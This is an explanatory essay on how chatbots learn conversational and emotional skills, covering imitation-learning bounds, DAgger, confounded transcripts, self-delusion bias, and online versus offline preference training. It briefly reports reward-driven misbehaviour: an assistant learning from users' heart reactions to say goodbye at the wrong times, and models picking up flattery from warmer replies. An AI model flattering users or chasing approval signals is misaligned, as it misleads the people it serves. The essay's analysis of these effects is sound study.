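A chatbot that imitates a good counsellor's transcripts has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If it gets the name of a man's late wife wrong and he answers curtly, it is more likely to make another mistake.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a limit on the damage, which Ross and Bagnell had proved in an earlier paper. A learner imitates an expert for T turns, and each turn has a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (completely wrong). The error rate ε is the average share of turns on which the learner would act differently from the expert, measured in situations that the expert got into. Then:

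learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + T²ε

With an error rate of 0.01 over 20 turns, the added loss can be as high as 20² × 0.01 = 4, equivalent to getting four turns completely wrong.

This is a worst case. Because the error rate is an average over turns, 0.01 could mean that the learner gets 20% of opening turns wrong and makes no mistakes later. If a bad opening ruins all 20 turns of the conversation, the expected number of ruined turns is 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the learner instead has a 1% chance of a mistake on every turn, and any mistake ruins the rest of the conversation, the expected number is about 2. If each mistake ruins only the turn it happens on, the expected number is 0.2.

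Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, in which the expert corrects the learner in situations the learner reached itself. With a chatbot, the developer would let the current version hold conversations and have the counsellor write what she would have said at each point. The developer would add these answers to the original transcripts, retrain the chatbot on the whole collection, and repeat. The limit then becomes:

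learner's expected cost ≤ expert's expected cost + uTε + a constant

Here ε is the error rate in the situations the learner gets into, and u is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If u is 1 and the error rate is still 0.01, the middle term is 20 × 0.01 = 0.2. The theory doesn't guarantee that the constant is small, so comparing 4 with 0.2 is mainly useful for showing how the totals grow with the length of the conversation. In a conversation of 40 turns, the limit for pure imitation rises from 4 to 16, while the corrected learner's term rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

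The better limit depends on several assumptions. The expert must be available to answer in any situation, including ones she would never have caused, and there must be enough rounds of correction. The learner must also imitate her as accurately in the situations it causes as in those she causes, although an offended widower is probably harder to answer than a calm one. Mistakes must also be recoverable. An apology may make up for using the wrong name, but if a chatbot reveals a woman's secret to her husband, no later reply can undo it. In that case u could be as high as 20, and the limit would return to 4.

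Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering in a racing game, playing *Super Mario Bros.* and recognising handwriting, none of which involves responding to people's feelings. Among the tasks that AI companies pay for, the closest equivalent is a trainer rewriting a poor reply in the chatbot's own conversation. A rating provides less information because it shows only that one reply was worse than another, not what an expert would have said, so the figure of 0.2 doesn't apply directly to RLHF. A large language model is also better able to recover from a mistake than this theory's worst case suggests, because it was trained on many quarrels and apologies by people less careful than the counsellor.

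### Why transcripts can mislead about what works

Recordings show which words came before a good result, but speakers choose their words to suit the situation. Suppose a phone company has 100 calm customers and 100 angry ones. Its agents offer a discount to 10 of the calm customers and 80 of the angry ones, because the angry ones are more likely to leave.

| | Stay without a discount | Stay with a discount |
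|---|---|---|
| Calm customers | 72 of 90 (80%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Angry customers | 4 of 20 (20%) | 32 of 80 (40%) |
| All customers | 76 of 110 (69%) | 41 of 90 (46%) |

In these invented figures, the discount helped both groups, yet overall, customers who received one were less likely to stay. A model that could recognise the anger could account for it. If the anger was only in the customers' voices and the model reads transcripts, it may learn that discounts make customers leave.

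If the company offered discounts at random, 65% of customers who got one would stay, compared with 50% of those who didn't, and the company could see the discount's true benefit. Feedback can work like this experiment. When a rater compares two replies to the same message, the situation is the same for both, so her preference for one must come from the replies or from chance.

Feedback from ordinary use doesn't have this advantage, which is how Meta's assistant learned from users' heart reactions to say goodbye at the wrong times. To gain this advantage, the developer has to vary the replies deliberately, and even a perfect experiment on ratings shows only what causes high ratings.

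### When a model treats its own words as evidence

An expert's words often depend on facts that the recording leaves out. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* that these missing facts can mislead a model even when it has unlimited recordings. In their simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so every box opened in the recordings contains the prize. A model that imitates the expert without knowing where the prize is will pick a box at random and then predict the prize with certainty, although the correct probability is still one half.

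The same thing can happen in conversation. Suppose a chatbot has learned from messages between close friends, who often already know each other's news. Half of the job interviews in these messages went well. Friends wrote "You must be relieved" after 90% of the good interviews and 10% of the bad ones, so in these messages that sentence is strong evidence that the interview went well.

A woman now tells the chatbot that she had an interview today. It knows nothing about how the interview went, but it writes "You must be relieved" because friends often do. She answers "I suppose", which is twice as likely after a bad interview as after a good one. A model that reads the conversation like any other transcript would calculate:

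odds of a good interview = starting odds × evidence from her words × evidence from its own words

This gives 1 × 1/2 × 9 = 4.5, or an 82% chance that the interview went well, so the chatbot may ask how she plans to celebrate. But its own sentence was a guess, so it contains no information about her day. Ortega and colleagues show that the correct calculation leaves out the factor of 9. The odds are then 1/2, or a 33% chance, and a gentler question would be wiser.

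The error matters most when people are vague. If the woman had said something 100 times as likely after a bad interview as after a good one, such as "No, it was a disaster", the estimate would have been 8% with the error and 1% without it. People are often vague about feelings, so the error is likely to appear in emotional conversation.

The error can also reinforce itself. Ortega and colleagues simulated a learner choosing repeatedly among five options, one of which paid off more often than the others. The learner imitated an expert who usually picked the best option. When it treated its own choices as evidence, it tended to repeat them, and it settled on a wrong option in two of the three reported runs. When it learned only from the payoffs, it came to favour the best option in all three.

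To prevent the error, they propose letting the model act first and then having an expert who knows the hidden fact show what she would have done. Training then raises the probability the model gives to that action. The procedure resembles DAgger but solves a different problem. DAgger helps less as a model gets better at imitating the expert, whereas this bias remains however good the imitation is, because the record doesn't include the expert's knowledge. Learning to avoid the bias from recordings alone was an unsolved problem in 2021.

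Ortega and colleagues did not measure how often chatbots make this mistake. Feedback on the chatbot's own conversations should discourage it, since a person who had a terrible interview is unlikely to reward congratulations. But this correction depends on her saying that the interview went badly, and a rater who reads the transcript afterwards may not know how it went either.

### The same judgements, with and without practice

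Learning from feedback differs from copying because the model receives judgements and usually trains on its own replies. To find out what the model's own replies contribute, researchers have compared "offline" training, which uses a fixed set of judged replies, with "online" training, which uses replies the model writes as it learns.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) compared an offline and an online training method, using the same human judgements for both, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. The offline method trained the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The online method first used those pairs to train a preference model, which then judged pairs of new replies that the chat model produced during training. Both methods used the same loss function.

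The researchers compared online and offline training on four datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and votes from Chatbot Arena. Online training reached a higher peak on all four. It also generally did better at the same distance from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. The gap was largest for summaries and helpfulness. With both methods, quality rose and then fell as the model moved further from its starting point, so online training did not prevent over-optimisation.

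The models trained offline were better at telling which of two replies people would prefer, but they wrote worse replies. Using larger models did not close the gap. Offline training worked better when the fixed replies resembled those the starting model would write, which fits Meta's finding that its social characters improved when trained on conversations with their latest version. However, these experiments used older models, and another preference model, rather than people, judged the results.

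The online method's advantage is puzzling because people gave it no additional information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods should produce the same model under ideal conditions. Training a reward model on people's judgements can lose information but can't add any, and having the chat model write more replies can't restore what was lost.

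They then tested the methods on summarising online posts, using the same starting model, data and training algorithm. In the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and the summaries that the reward model ranked highest and lowest became the new training pair. Online training again produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. It even improved a model that had already been trained offline on the same judgements. Nearly tripling the number of posts used for practice made almost no difference, so the benefit did not come simply from having more posts to practise on.

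Swamy and colleagues think the best explanation is that judging is often easier than producing. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule for recognising a good summary. Online training searches only for ways of writing that satisfy that rule, whereas offline training must learn to write well directly from the examples. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the writing model picked out good summaries about as well as one of the same size.

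Good conversation is probably easier to recognise than to produce, up to a point. Most people can tell which of two condolence messages is kinder, though few could write the kinder one. But judging whether a message will help someone a month later may be as hard as writing it. If so, practice with feedback will mainly improve qualities people recognise immediately, such as warmth and fluency.

These experiments also leave out the information people add when they react to each new version of a chatbot, which is one of the main attractions of learning from live conversation. However, Swamy and colleagues question the usual argument that practice teaches a model to recover from mistakes, because a model writing a single reply can't change its earlier words. Across several turns it can apologise or ask what the person meant, so the argument is stronger for conversations than for summaries.

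### Does feedback teach anything new?

Researchers disagree about whether feedback gives a model new abilities or mostly brings out what it learned in pretraining. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) take the second view in *LIMA*. Their "superficial alignment hypothesis" is that a model gains almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people.

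Researchers made LIMA by fine-tuning a pretrained model with 65 billion weights on only 1,000 examples, without ratings or a reward model. Most of the examples were questions and answers from websites, and the researchers wrote some themselves. On 300 test messages, people judged LIMA's responses at least as good as those of an OpenAI model trained with human feedback in 65% of cases, and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%.

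None of the 1,000 examples was a conversation of several turns, so the researchers tested LIMA in ten conversations. In six of them, it failed to follow a request within the first three exchanges. They then fine-tuned a new version with 30 conversations added to the examples. By their own grading, the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations could hardly teach a model to converse from scratch, so it must have learned most of what it needed beforehand.

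The test is limited evidence about interpersonal skill. It covered only ten conversations, and the grades measured how well the replies met the user's requests, not whether anyone felt comforted or changed their mind. GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, also still gave the better reply more often than LIMA did.

Later studies have not settled the matter. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) notes that such results show only that simple methods work to some degree. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) adds that supporters have relied on three kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few of a model's weights is enough, and that a well-written prompt is enough. Nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, so critics could also interpret the terms in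 their own way.

The definition matters because repeated selection can make a very rare reply common. One round of best-of-12 sampling can make a reply at most 12 times as likely, but the effect grows if the developer trains the model to reproduce the selected replies exactly and then repeats the process. If the original model would write a reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model ranks that reply above all others, it would appear 1.4% of the time after two rounds, 16% after three and 87% after four. Feedback would only have brought out a reply the model could already produce, but no user of the original model would have noticed that ability.

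### The case for taking part

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argues that text and recordings can never be enough to learn language. It describes five increasingly broad sources of learning: a small collection of texts, the internet, sights and sounds, physical action, and social life. It claims that nobody can learn language from the radio, from television, or alone. To learn what words do to other people, a learner has to use them and see the effect, for example by negotiating or offering emotional support.

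One of their examples is the phrase "Don't be a fool!", which may sound playful to most people but hurt someone who once struggled at school. A model that had read every novel might still not know which kind of person it was talking to, but it could find out from that person's reaction.

Bisk and colleagues argued for this but did not test it in an experiment. They thought that training on more text was reaching diminishing returns, but language models have improved enormously since 2020 while still training mainly on text. Their point about individual reactions has held up better, although a chatbot can often use such a reaction within the conversation without any change to its weights.

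People who believe social contact is essential to learning often cite research on infants. In an experiment by Patricia Kuhl and colleagues, babies growing up with English had 12 sessions of Mandarin between the ages of 9 and 10 months. *Plasticity after perceptual narrowing for voice perception* reports that babies who spent the sessions with Mandarin speakers in person regained the ability to distinguish certain Mandarin sounds, but those who had the same training from video or audio recordings did not.

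Other studies found that babies can learn from recordings. Babies of 8 to 10 months got better at telling apart faces of another race after three weeks of daily videos, and 12-month-olds regained sensitivity to foreign musical rhythms after listening to a CD at home. *Theta brain rhythms index perceptual narrowing in infant speech perception* says that babies learn speech sounds through both statistical patterns and social contact. Live speakers may also have helped in the Mandarin study by holding the babies' attention, and a language model has no trouble paying attention. Telling sounds apart is also a very different skill from consoling someone.

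In *Norm Participation Grounds Language*, Schlangen (2022) makes a different argument for taking part. He thinks language gets its meaning from a community's standards for using it correctly, which members can enforce, dispute and renegotiate. Adding video to a model's training doesn't make the model a participant if it still only observes. Ratings make a chatbot a partial participant because they hold it to people's standards, but it has no way to argue that a rater was wrong.

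In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect AI systems to surpass human abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver compared this to a baby exploring its world. A leading example, according to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, is AlphaProof, which learned mathematics by interacting with a program that checks proofs. Conversation, however, has no such checker, and the program that learned the game Diplomacy only by playing against itself did poorly in games with several people.

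The 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues offer some evidence that models learn all the methods of persuasion in pretraining, but that people's reactions must be measured to find out which one to use. A short instruction to use facts helped about as much as the reward model did, so the models must already have had the ability. But nobody could have confidently chosen that instruction from reading alone, since methods that campaigners think highly of did worse than a plain request.

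### What reading and watching do better

Text provides far more information than ratings do. A choice between two replies contains at most one bit, the amount in a yes-or-no answer, so the 118,000 choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data contain at most 118,000 bits. When a model has a perplexity of 8, about CICERO's level on Diplomacy messages, each token of text provides an average of 3 bits. At that rate, about 39,000 tokens, or roughly 30,000 words, would provide as much information as all those choices could. Most of the information in text has nothing to do with how to treat people, while every choice is evidence of what a rater wanted. Still, no developer could collect enough ratings to teach a model everything it learns from books and forums.

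This breadth matters most in rare situations. If one conversation in 100,000 involves a parent whose child has gone missing, a developer with 118,000 comparisons can expect about one example, but memoirs, news interviews and support forums contain many. Bisk and colleagues warn that ordinary training on text can drown out rare events, so a model may not learn them well even when the text includes examples. They also point out that watching helps because video records what everyone can see, which people rarely write down.

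Reading is also safer. A model that learns to talk with suicidal people by trying out replies will make some of its mistakes with people in danger. Transcripts from a crisis line let it learn from past conversations, though using them raises serious privacy questions.

A recording can be reused for free, whereas Meta had to keep buying new judgements, partly because its characters kept changing. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that offline methods are much simpler and cheaper than online ones, despite their worse results. However, Zhou and colleagues found that writing good examples took so much mental effort that the approach would be hard to scale up.

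Finally, training on transcripts never rewards a model for discovering a new way to please someone, because the next line stays the same whatever the model predicts. The model can still learn flattery from the people it imitates, as the models that copied warmer replies did. Some text also comes with readers' ratings. When Zhou and colleagues chose examples for LIMA, they found that the Reddit answers with the most votes tended to be funny or sarcastic rather than helpful, so they selected the Reddit examples by hand.
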